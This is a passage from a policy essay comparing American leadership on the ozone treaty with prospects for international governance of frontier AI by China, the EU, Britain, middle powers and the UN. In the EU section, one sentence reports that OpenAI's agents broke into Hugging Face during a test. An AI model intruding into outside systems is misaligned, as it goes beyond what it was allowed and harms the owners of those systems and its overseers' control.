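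This affects how much the United States has to offer as well as whether the bargain is fair. If a safety rule slows only China, then K includes the ground China loses to the United States, and it might be 80 instead of 20. No plausible number of chips would make up for that, especially if China expected to make good ones itself within a few years. If the same rule slows both countries, much of that loss disappears. The United States could then offer fewer chips and still have a better chance of agreement.

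## How far American power explains the ozone treaty

In 1987 the United States met all four conditions for leadership on ozone. It had about a third of the world's CFC business, a large interest in limiting CFCs, a president who had chosen the stronger treaty, and trade that other countries did not want to lose. It then got most of the treaty it had asked for. Ozone therefore looks like the best case for hegemonic stability theory, although other explanations fit much of the same evidence. The United States has since resisted parts of the treaty, and those episodes are a better test of whether cooperation weakens when its leader holds back.

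### The hegemonic reading

Birdal makes the theory's case most directly. He argues that the United States was Olson's privileged actor because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever others did, and it was powerful enough to punish countries that stayed out. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which on the figures he uses would have cost the United States $325 billion and returned $12 billion. The United States stayed out, and Kyoto's members had no comparable threat against other countries that refused to join. Birdal thinks losing the American market would have been ruinous for China and India, so the American government could have pressed hard for climate limits if it had wanted them.

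This comparison is better evidence about American interests than about American power. The United States was at least as dominant in 1997 as in 1987, since the Soviet Union had collapsed in between, yet it led on the Montreal Protocol and refused the Kyoto Protocol. Power also cannot by itself explain when governments agreed to cut CFCs. In 1985 the United States was already one of the largest CFC producers and was pressing for controls with the Toronto Group, but the Vienna Convention required no cuts. Governments agreed to cuts two years later, although American power had hardly changed.

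Birdal also reproduces EPA's projections of ozone loss, which show that the United States was privileged only in a limited sense.

| Ozone lost by | No controls | Cuts by the United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.2% |

Acting alone, the United States would have prevented about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050 and almost none of the loss expected by 2100. Delaying the loss would still have been very valuable to Americans, but the United States could not have protected the ozone layer alone for more than a few decades. It needed other countries to cut their emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, so its influence over them mattered more than its willingness to pay.

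The United States needed more or less influence depending on what other countries stood to gain. Birdal imagines a game in which each country that cuts gives up 3 but brings a benefit of 6 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone still comes out 3 ahead, so every country cuts without pressure from a leader. He thinks this roughly describes the industrial countries, because he assumes their gains resembled the American ones. In his view, only poorer countries needed the threat of trade sanctions.

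If so, it is odd that Britain, France and Japan resisted for years. They may have had more to lose than Birdal assumes, in which case American pressure probably moved them. Or they may not have understood how much they stood to gain, and better information could have persuaded them without American pressure.

### Scientists and the State Department

European governments had a reason to distrust information from Americans. The ozone layer first became a political issue in the United States in the early 1970s, when environmentalists cited it in opposing a planned fleet of supersonic airliners. According to Birdal, the British and French, who were building their own supersonic airliner, suspected that the Americans were really worried about European dominance of supersonic travel.

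Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a network of scientists and sympathetic officials overcame this sort of resistance. He calls this network an epistemic community, meaning a group of experts who share an understanding of a problem and how to address it. His evidence includes more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain and France, and at UNEP's headquarters in Nairobi. Members of the community collected findings, took them to governments and manufacturers, and helped write CFC policies. Some persuaded individual officials, while others took over the channels through which governments received advice.

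Haas's argument partly relies on American power. He thinks the community had its greatest effect by changing what the United States and DuPont did, which then changed the choices facing other governments and companies. The scientists therefore shaped what the United States wanted, and others had to respond because of its size.

The community was also heavily American. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, includes scientists from NASA, Harvard and the universities of Michigan and California. It also includes Paul Crutzen, who worked in Germany, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, and John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, counts as a member, it is hard to separate the influence of shared science from that of American diplomacy.

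Scientific evidence could persuade governments even when American pressure had not. Britain was among the most reluctant governments in 1987, but in March 1989, after the scientific case had strengthened a good deal, it hosted a conference in London that urged faster action on CFCs.

### What each country stood to lose

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer another explanation in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*. They predict a government's position from how much damage its country would suffer and how much cutting pollution would cost.

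| | Cuts are cheap | Cuts are expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Country is vulnerable | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Country is not vulnerable | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers are countries that want strict rules, and draggers are countries that resist them. Intermediates have good reasons on both sides, and bystanders have little reason to care. This scheme can explain a good deal. A country may also change categories without outside pressure when new technology makes cuts cheaper.

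The scheme works less well for the two governments whose changes of position arguably mattered most. It classifies the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta treat these as problem cases. The lawsuit, Congress and Shultz probably explain part of the American case, and a measure of national vulnerability includes none of them. West Germany changed its position partly because American diplomats had lobbied it, and analyzing each country separately leaves out that kind of influence.

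### Companies set much of the pace

Falkner puts companies at the centre of his explanation, especially after 1987, because they had what he calls technological power. Governments could order a phase-out, but only companies knew whether they could make a refrigerator or a circuit board without CFCs.

His best example is CFC-113, a solvent that the Defense and Commerce departments wanted to exempt from the first cut. Electronics companies said they could not do without it. The American military made the problem worse, because it was the world's largest buyer of electronics and required suppliers to use CFC solvents. In 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards instead. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

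Inventing a substitute for CFCs does not require a hegemon. Birdal distinguishes public goods that depend on everyone's total effort, such as lower CFC emissions, from those that depend on the single best effort, such as the invention of a substitute. Once one laboratory succeeds, further attempts add little. A country with many good laboratories is more likely to make the discovery, but its government does not have to coerce anyone.

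Falkner's account is more convincing on how members tightened the treaty than on why they signed it. The electronics companies began looking for alternatives to CFCs only after the signing, and most other users had taken little part in the debate until then. The electronics companies' success in finding alternatives then made stricter regulation possible.

Companies also help explain why the United States soon lost its lead. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest German producer, backed an eventual phase-out. CFCs made up only about 0.5 percent of its sales, and its managers did not want more bad publicity. The West German government then pushed the European Community, where Britain and France were still reluctant, towards a complete ban by 2000. President George H. W. Bush announced the same goal for the United States one day after the Community did, provided safe substitutes were available.

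By the early 1990s, the United States and Europe had nearly reversed roles. Most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, CFC substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer, while American producers had invested in them and wanted more time. Under hegemonic stability theory, the treaty should have weakened once the American government became more cautious. Instead, its members kept tightening it, and more of the pressure came from Europeans.

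### Against a single cause

In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, Grundmann (1998) argues that neither the pursuit of profit nor scientific consensus explains the treaty, and instead traces the order of events. In his account, two rival networks of officials, scientists, companies and campaigners competed over policy. One prevailed by winning allies from the other, which eventually fell apart.

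Grundmann's approach fits what happened quite well. DuPont left the industry's united front in 1986, West Germany moved away from Britain and France, and European aerosol makers later gave up on CFCs. Each defection made it harder for the remaining opponents to claim that cuts were impossible. The approach's weakness is that an observer in 1986 could not easily have told which network would win. But Grundmann's objection to single causes is sound. Haas's explanation depends on American power to account for the spread of the scientists' views, and Birdal's depends on someone having told governments what they stood to gain.

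### Canada, the Nordic countries and UNEP

Some governments with little power had been working on ozone for years. Canada and Sweden were among the few countries where it was a domestic issue in the 1970s. Norway hosted the like-minded governments in 1980, and Canada hosted the informal meeting that gave the Toronto Group its name. The Vienna Convention showed that these countries could not deliver cuts. They probably contributed most by keeping controls on the agenda and making it harder for the Europeans to dismiss controls as an American commercial scheme.

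The European position also depended partly on which countries chaired the Community's environment ministers, a rotation the United States did not control. Haas notes that the past, present and future chairs wrote the first draft of the Community's policy, and that each chair served for only six months. When Britain was not among the three, the group could support stricter controls, though Britain could still block them in the full committee.

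Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, could not threaten to close a market and had little money to offer, but he could help with the lack of trust that makes a k-group fragile. At his Geneva meeting in April 1987, each delegation could see what the others might accept. UNEP also convened a scientific meeting in 1987 to compare how different control plans would affect the ozone layer, which gave governments common figures to argue over. Tolba had also run UNEP during the failed talks of 1983 to 1985, so a good broker was not enough. The treaty also needed an American government ready to push for it and a European Community ready to change its position.

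American power explains part of the outcome. The United States supplied the treaty's structure, much of the lobbying and the most credible threat of lost trade. Without the United States, a treaty would probably have come later and been weaker, perhaps closer to the Community's plan to cap production capacity. American support also mattered for bringing the treaty into force, because without it nearly all the other consuming countries would have had to ratify.

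But the Community could also have prevented a useful agreement, because either side could have ruined the other's effort by continuing to produce. This looks more like a k-group of two, led by the United States, than a single hegemon providing for everyone.

### The same power can block

A country that is hard to leave out of an agreement can also hold it back. Falkner's *American hegemony and the global environment* (2005), as cited in Bukharin's *Environmental Multilateralism* (2017), called American hegemony the basis for "both international leadership and veto power". Falkner thinks domestic politics mostly determines which of the two the United States chooses, because American governments have rarely seen the environment as a strategic necessity. In LSE's *What is the role of great powers in the international politics*, he also argues that a country able to do serious damage to the environment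 can turn that ability into a veto in negotiations.

Still, a single objection does not always succeed. The United States has tried to slow or limit the ozone regime at least three times, with different results.

### The fund for developing countries

The first came less than three years after Montreal. China and India had not joined the treaty, and both expected to make many more refrigerators. They wanted richer countries to pay the extra cost of making them without CFCs. In the spring of 1990 the Bush administration told other governments that it opposed providing new money for this. The sums were small, but officials feared setting a precedent for climate change, where the costs could be far larger.

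Allied governments, members of Congress and American companies objected, and in June, shortly before the treaty's members met in London, the White House changed its mind. It insisted on wording that said the fund set no precedent. In London, the members created the fund and agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. The fund's budget for the first three years was at most $240 million, and the United States paid about a quarter. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

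The reversal fit American interests. Americans needed other countries' cuts, so losing the two most populous countries over tens of millions of dollars a year would have been a poor bargain. Allies and companies made that case to the White House, and they never had to find out whether they could run the fund without American money. The episode therefore shows that other members could bring a reluctant leader back, but leaves open whether they could have managed without one.

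### Exemptions for strawberries

American objections did more damage in the dispute over methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, especially before planting strawberries. The treaty's members first acted against it in 1992 and later set phase-out deadlines of 2005 for industrial countries and 2015 for developing ones. A country could request an exemption for a critical use if its farmers had no adequate alternative.

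Gareau (2012), in *Theorizing Environmental Governance of the World-System*, reports that the United States requested almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, more than half of what all countries asked for. In 2003 a task force of economists working for the treaty had found that most exemption requests reflected an unwillingness to make an economically sensible switch. American delegates said they would accept the report only as a "learning process". The treaty's members dissolved the task force the same year, though Gareau acknowledges that nobody can show a direct link.

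The dispute continued through a deadlocked meeting in 2003 and a special meeting in 2004. At one point the United States threatened to leave the treaty. In November 2004 the members approved more methyl bromide than their technical committee had recommended. Fourteen other developed countries, many of which had earlier supported a complete phase-out and had never asked for exemptions, also negotiated larger amounts. New Zealand worried that countries with stockpiles, such as the United States, would have an advantage over those without.

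A leader's example can evidently weaken a rule as well as strengthen it. Once American growers had an exemption, other governments did not want their farmers to compete without one. Developing countries also complained, because they had found workable alternatives, often with help from the London fund, and might now lose sales to farmers still using the gas.

Gareau attributes the American position to the country's decline as a hegemon. He argues that as its economy weakened relative to others, the United States used its remaining influence to protect industries facing new competition. A lobbyist he met in 2004 complained that Mexico was flooding the market with strawberries. The complaint suggests protectionism, but rising powers practise it too, as the United States did with the Smoot-Hawley tariff in 1930. A well-organised group of growers in California and Florida seems enough to explain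 the American position.

The damage was real but limited. Use of methyl bromide rose in 2005 and then gradually fell. By 2012 the European Union had stopped needing it, while the United States was still requesting exemptions. California's strawberry harvest kept growing as use of the gas declined, which suggests the original requests were larger than necessary. The United States stayed in the treaty, and the members did not reopen the rules on CFCs. They accepted several more years of ozone-destroying emissions in exchange for its participation.

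### The retreat on HFCs

Most recently, the Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, the replacement gases that warm the climate. Developed countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85 percent by the mid-2030s, and developing countries agreed to later deadlines. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) reports that full participation was expected to reduce warming by 0.4 degrees Celsius by 2100, and that 163 countries and the European Union had ratified the amendment by April 2026.

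The United States was a late and partial leader on HFCs. In 2020 Trump signed a bipartisan law to reduce them, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment. In Trump's second term, Congress stopped American payments to the fund. The EPA has reduced border enforcement against smuggled chemicals, and in April 2026 observers expected it to propose delaying some domestic rules, possibly by up to ten years.

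Other countries had already gone further. Denmark extended its carbon tax to HFCs in 2000. The European Union cut its HFCs by more than 40 percent between 2015 and 2023, and Canada by a quarter between 2019 and 2022. By 2020 more than 26,000 European supermarkets had moved away from HFCs, compared with about 600 American ones. Manufacturers can now choose from several replacements, including propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide, without needing an American company to invent one.

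*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* concludes that further American shocks would probably be significant but not fatal. That seems reasonable for the rules, which other governments continue to follow. The fund is more vulnerable, because the United States had been providing about a quarter of its money. Smaller donors cannot easily fill a gap that large, even steady ones such as Canada, which ranked fifth among contributors from 1991 to 2025. Poorer countries that counted on the fund's help may cut controlled chemicals more slowly.

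The American retreat has also been limited. As of April 2026, Trump had not withdrawn from the amendment, and nobody in Congress had formally tried to repeal the 2020 law. American manufacturers still supported it, partly because they could lose access to foreign markets if the United States failed to comply, under the same trade rules that American diplomats had once used to bring other countries in. Several states were also ready to adopt their own limits if the federal ones weakened, as 13 states did between 2018 and 2020.

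### Starting a regime and keeping one

The three episodes support Keohane's view that a regime can outlast its leader's enthusiasm, but they do not show that the ozone treaty could have survived an American exit. The United States threatened to leave over methyl bromide but never did. The other members gave way, which suggests they thought they needed the United States.

If the United States had refused to pay in 1990, China and India might have stayed out of the treaty while their use of CFCs was growing. By 2025 American support was less necessary because the countries in the treaty had eliminated nearly all the original chemicals, companies were selling replacements, and European governments had years of experience with stricter rules. These changes happened while the treaty was working, often with American help, so they could not have replaced that help at the beginning.

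Ozone is only one case of how a regime starts, and one in which the United States was willing. It supports the fairly modest claim that a large producer that wants limits can greatly speed up an agreement if it can persuade or pressure the other large producers. The case does not prove that this producer has to be a hegemon, since the European Community was almost as important, and scientists, companies and smaller states all helped to change the Community's position. Kyoto suggests that governments can bring a treaty into force without the United States, but also that such a treaty may do little if the largest emitters accept no limits.

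American reluctance therefore probably does more harm before a treaty exists than after it has worked for several decades. After 1987, governments that disagreed with Washington could defend rules they had already adopted, and in 1990 American companies supported them. On frontier AI, governments that want binding limits have no such rules to defend and would have to start without the support the United States gave the ozone talks.

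## Whether another state or coalition could lead on AI

Computing power for AI is much more concentrated than CFC production was in the 1980s. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* puts the American share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Such counts may miss undisclosed machines, but the ranking is not in doubt. Any government other than China's that tried to replace the United States as leader would be asking others to limit computing power when it has little of its own.

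A government could still lead in a weaker sense, by shaping what a common rule contains or how soon governments agree on it. Starting a regime would take more, because the government would have to bring most frontier development under that rule.

### China offers an organisation

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI worldwide at a conference in Shanghai. Most of its thirteen points are about spreading the technology through data centres, open-source software, shared data, common standards and help for poorer countries. In the one point on safety, China proposes risk assessments, testing and the exchange of information about threats, but nothing in the plan would limit how capable a model may become.

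Li also proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). WAICO will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI safe, fair and beneficial. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review, 2026, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*).

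China says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, and its 2025 plan supported the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue. But China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. The two positions can be reconciled, because China can benefit from both forums. It can expect a sympathetic audience in the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority, and an organisation in Shanghai gives it a second forum, in which the United States has no seat. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a Chinese state report, quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023.

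Many governments like what China is offering. Arab48, an Arabic news site, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among WAICO's founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Joining doesn't seem to commit a government to China's side. In Shanghai in July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised Chinese leadership, but in September he signed a European-led appeal for control of frontier models. Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO four months before the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to them, a rule that must have made a second supplier more attractive.

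China's best claim to lead is that it is the only candidate with its own frontier developers to restrain. It also has binding domestic rules that require companies to register public generative AI services and assess their security before launch and, since September 2025, to label AI-generated content. These rules show that the Chinese government can make its developers wait for permission. But Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article from February 2026, points out that the government leaves little room for public debate about risk that conflicts with Xi's technological ambitions.

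The Chinese government has not offered to slow down. In August 2025 it set targets for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai of balancing development and security.

China might gain more than the United States from a ceiling on AI capability. If governments set the ceiling at the level of today's best American models, Chinese companies could still catch up, so China would give up less. Chinese diplomats haven't proposed this, perhaps because they doubt that Washington would comply, or because the ministries that want growth have more influence than anyone who wants a ceiling.

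China has some leverage over the United States because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended the controls for a year as part of a trade truce with Trump. China was bargaining over tariffs and American export controls, and asked for nothing on AI safety. The United States has likewise not used its chip controls to seek concessions on AI safety.

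The main objection to Chinese leadership is that WAICO gives its members benefits and requires little of them, and most members have no frontier developers to restrain. WAICO could spread Chinese standards and models widely, but it could not limit the American companies where most of the danger currently arises, and so far China has not used it to limit Chinese companies.

### Europe's law and Europe's market

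The European Union already has a binding law on the most capable models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The model's developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

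These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, and order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American official has comparable published powers over a frontier developer.

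The EU has meanwhile passed a law postponing the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or controls machinery, so the delay barely affects frontier models. It still weakens the Commission's position abroad, because other governments have seen companies get more time after complaining about the cost.

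The legal scholar Anu Bradford explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how European rules can spread. Companies that want European customers must follow European rules, and many find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of the business. Rules spread this way only if a company cannot easily treat Europe separately. Safety testing meets this condition, since a model tested for Europe has been tested for everyone. Release dates do not, because a company can release a model in other places first. In 2024 Meta kept one of its models out of Europe because it thought the rules were too uncertain, but released it elsewhere.

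How strict a rule the market can carry depends on how much of a developer's profit comes from Europe. Let M be that profit and K the cost to the developer of complying. It will stay in the market and comply if

M > K

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer earns 100 worldwide, including 20 in Europe. It would pay 5 for audits to keep the 20. But it would leave Europe rather than accept a ceiling on capability that would cost it 60, because leaving would cost only 20.

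The record so far is consistent with companies accepting European rules when compliance is easy. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Commission's code of practice on the duties for general-purpose models, although Meta refused. Signatories are expected to assess risks and write reports, but each company decides how much risk it will accept.

Europe would count as a pusher in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme because it has a strong interest in safety and few large developers that would lose from it. But its one well-known frontier company, France's Mistral, has had more influence than its size would suggest. When governments negotiated the EU's AI Act in 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers that had barely started.

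It is less clear whether the EU wants to lead others into anything new. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the European-led appeal in September, but three weeks later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). She was responding to a debate in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries had prepared a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containing models and keep a register of incidents.

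Virkkunen seems overconfident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission can argue that the duties for systemic-risk models apply throughout development, but a company could answer that a model it never sells was never on the market. The Act also cannot bind a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that doesn't want European customers.

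The biggest weakness in the case for Europe is that the EU of 2026 regulates AI but has very little of the industry. The European Community's consent to a CFC treaty mattered a great deal in 1987 because it had the factories that made the chemicals. The EU can threaten an AI developer with the loss of European sales, but not much else.

### Britain as host and examiner

Britain was the first to get the United States and China to sign the same statement on AI risk. It held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

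The Bletchley declaration set no limits, and later hosts moved the summits away from safety. Mint notes that the word "safety" was in the title of the Bletchley summit but not in that of the next one, in Seoul. The theme was "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Britain had started the summits but did not control them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement.

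The AI Security Institute has been a more durable source of British influence. Britain set it up as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Britain can therefore offer technical expertise in negotiations as well as host them.

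In September 2026 the institute nearly lost its access. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the Trump administration had asked the two companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The news came out the week Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says Anthropic stopped British officials from examining its Mythos 5.1 model because of the request.

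The White House gave way in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because Britain's AI Security Institute can examine an American model only while the model's developer, and in practice the White House, allows it. An American company also owns Google DeepMind, which is based in London. By contrast, when the British Antarctic Survey reported the loss of ozone over Halley in 1985, its scientists had used their own instrument at their own station, and no foreign government could have stopped them.

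Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps governments agree on "a single set of global principles and standards". Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will give him a good opportunity, and he has promised to make AI its main focus. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency the year before, asked the group not to create any new AI institutions. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

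Britain's commitments are limited for a country with this ambition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain was "noticeably absent" from September's appeal, and that ministers are still considering how to legislate even for mandatory reports of serious incidents. Burnham may have stayed out of joint statements to keep Trump's goodwill, which the institute needs. That would be a sensible way for a broker to protect its access. But a broker also needs the parties, however reluctant, to want a bargain, and the American government was at least willing to discuss one at the time of the Bletchley declaration.

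### Middle powers together

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The text on the Finnish president's website has 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Four of the countries, Canada, Denmark, Finland and Norway, had belonged to the Toronto Group on ozone.

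The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to do their work. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain "capability thresholds".

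Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no institution and names no thresholds. The call also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Convening governments when a model crosses a threshold would be useful, but the cuts the ozone negotiators agreed on were meant to happen without another meeting. If the institution is ever created, someone will still have to decide what happens once governments meet.

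Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, would like the proposed AI body to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, from DCNews, says he is willing to place it outside the UN so that nobody rejects it just for being part of the UN. The Atomic Energy Agency is a slightly awkward model for middle powers because it began with a willing superpower, the United States, when President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953.

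President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had not signed the Nordic text, held his own meeting on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the resulting Paris Call. They promised outside testing and ways to shut a model down. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the Paris Call, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked means of enforcement.

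Only six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already signed the Nordic call, so Macron mainly brought in the companies. That had some value, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now made safety promises to foreign governments as well as to Trump. Google and Meta did not join. Neither the United States nor China signed, though Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting.

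Other proposals are meant to give middle powers more leverage. In *Capability club*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea pool their money and research to develop their own frontier AI. They would start far behind. The think tank counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world.

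A club of this kind would make its members more able to lead, but it might also make them less interested in limits on AI capability. A middle power can now support such limits without giving up a product of its own. Once seven governments have spent years building a frontier model to escape dependence on Washington and Beijing, they may well see limits as an attempt to keep them behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly proposes that middle powers work together to preserve some technological choice, because none can match the two leaders alone. Neither proposal is primarily a plan for binding the United States and China.

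PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which the political writers Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets depend on safety rules. Developers would have to accept pre-release tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want the group to agree on its demands before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

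In the earlier example, the developer would leave Europe rather than accept a rule costing more than 20. If a wider group of countries provided 45 of its 100 in profit, it would also accept a rule costing 30, such as a long delay while outsiders tested the model. It would still reject the ceiling that cost 60. Combining markets could therefore let countries demand much stronger safety checks than Europe can alone, though probably not a limit on a frontier company's most profitable activity. The threat of losing market access would also work less well against Chinese developers that publish their weights.

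The group would have to stay united, but each member would be tempted to let its own hospitals and companies use the newest model while its partners refused it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended Macron's meeting by video and supported closer cooperation on evaluating risks, but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models. South Korea, India and Japan did not sign the original Nordic call.

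### Could they withhold the machines?

Middle powers make several things that frontier AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and German companies supply the mirrors and lasers for those machines. Japanese companies make other essential tools and chemicals. South Korea produces most of the high-bandwidth memory. In principle, this gives middle powers more leverage than any country had over CFCs, which several countries could make for themselves.

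Withholding chipmaking equipment from China is easy because the United States wants the same thing, and the Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales there. Using the equipment to put pressure on the United States would be much harder, because Nvidia's chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan and the Dutch would have to stop supplying those factories. Machines from the Dutch company ASML also contain American parts, which gives the American government a claim to control them. Chips already in American data centres would keep running, so a cutoff would slow the next generation of models without affecting the current one.

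Birdal argued that the ozone treaty's trade restrictions were credible because the countries imposing them gained from doing so. Countries that imposed similar restrictions over AI would lose sales and probably provoke retaliation. The Dutch prime minister signed both 2026 appeals, but nothing suggests that his government has considered enforcing them by withholding lithography machines.

Middle powers also claim skilled researchers as an asset. Many of the people who build frontier models were trained in London, Toronto, Montreal and Paris. But a government can't easily withhold talent, because researchers can move, and the companies with the most compute tend to attract them.

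Gideon Rachman made the broader objection in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the United States and China, and that AI will make this worse. Earlier that year, the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, which supports his view. If a coalition threatened to keep American models out, Washington might cut off its access first.

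A dependent coalition can still be useful. American companies need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres, and the White House wants the world to adopt American technology, so both would lose if a large group of countries bought elsewhere or waited. Middle powers therefore have enough influence to ask for audits and incident reports, which OpenAI and Anthropic have largely said they accept.

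### What the United Nations has done so far

The General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve for three years and do not represent governments or companies. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the dialogue opened in Geneva. A first short brief on a single subject followed in September, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. The full report is due in 2027.

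The preliminary report gave governments a common description of the problem. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that by the time governments have enough evidence to choose good safeguards, it may be too late to put them in place.

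The ozone negotiators were less uncertain about how much limits would help, because they had models that could estimate the effect of a given cut. The AI panel has no such models, so it can tell governments that the danger is serious but not yet how much safer a particular limit would make them.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, identifies another difficulty: governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need to be free of political influence to be believed. A panel that loses either kind of trust will soon lose its authority. Having members from every region makes the panel more politically acceptable, but may make it harder for the panel to speak bluntly about particular countries.

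The General Assembly gave the Geneva dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July, no power to adopt binding rules. It also restricted both the dialogue and the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes some of the competition that makes limits hardest to agree on.

Still, the UN, unlike the other candidates, is open to countries with no AI industry, many of which host data centres or would have to live with the results of a catastrophe. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai. If most of the world helped to write a treaty, fewer countries would stay outside it, and even one holdout could do great harm with frontier AI. But the UN can act only as far as its members let it. Washington has rejected centralised international governance of AI, and the United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, can each veto any binding decision there.

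### Who could start a regime

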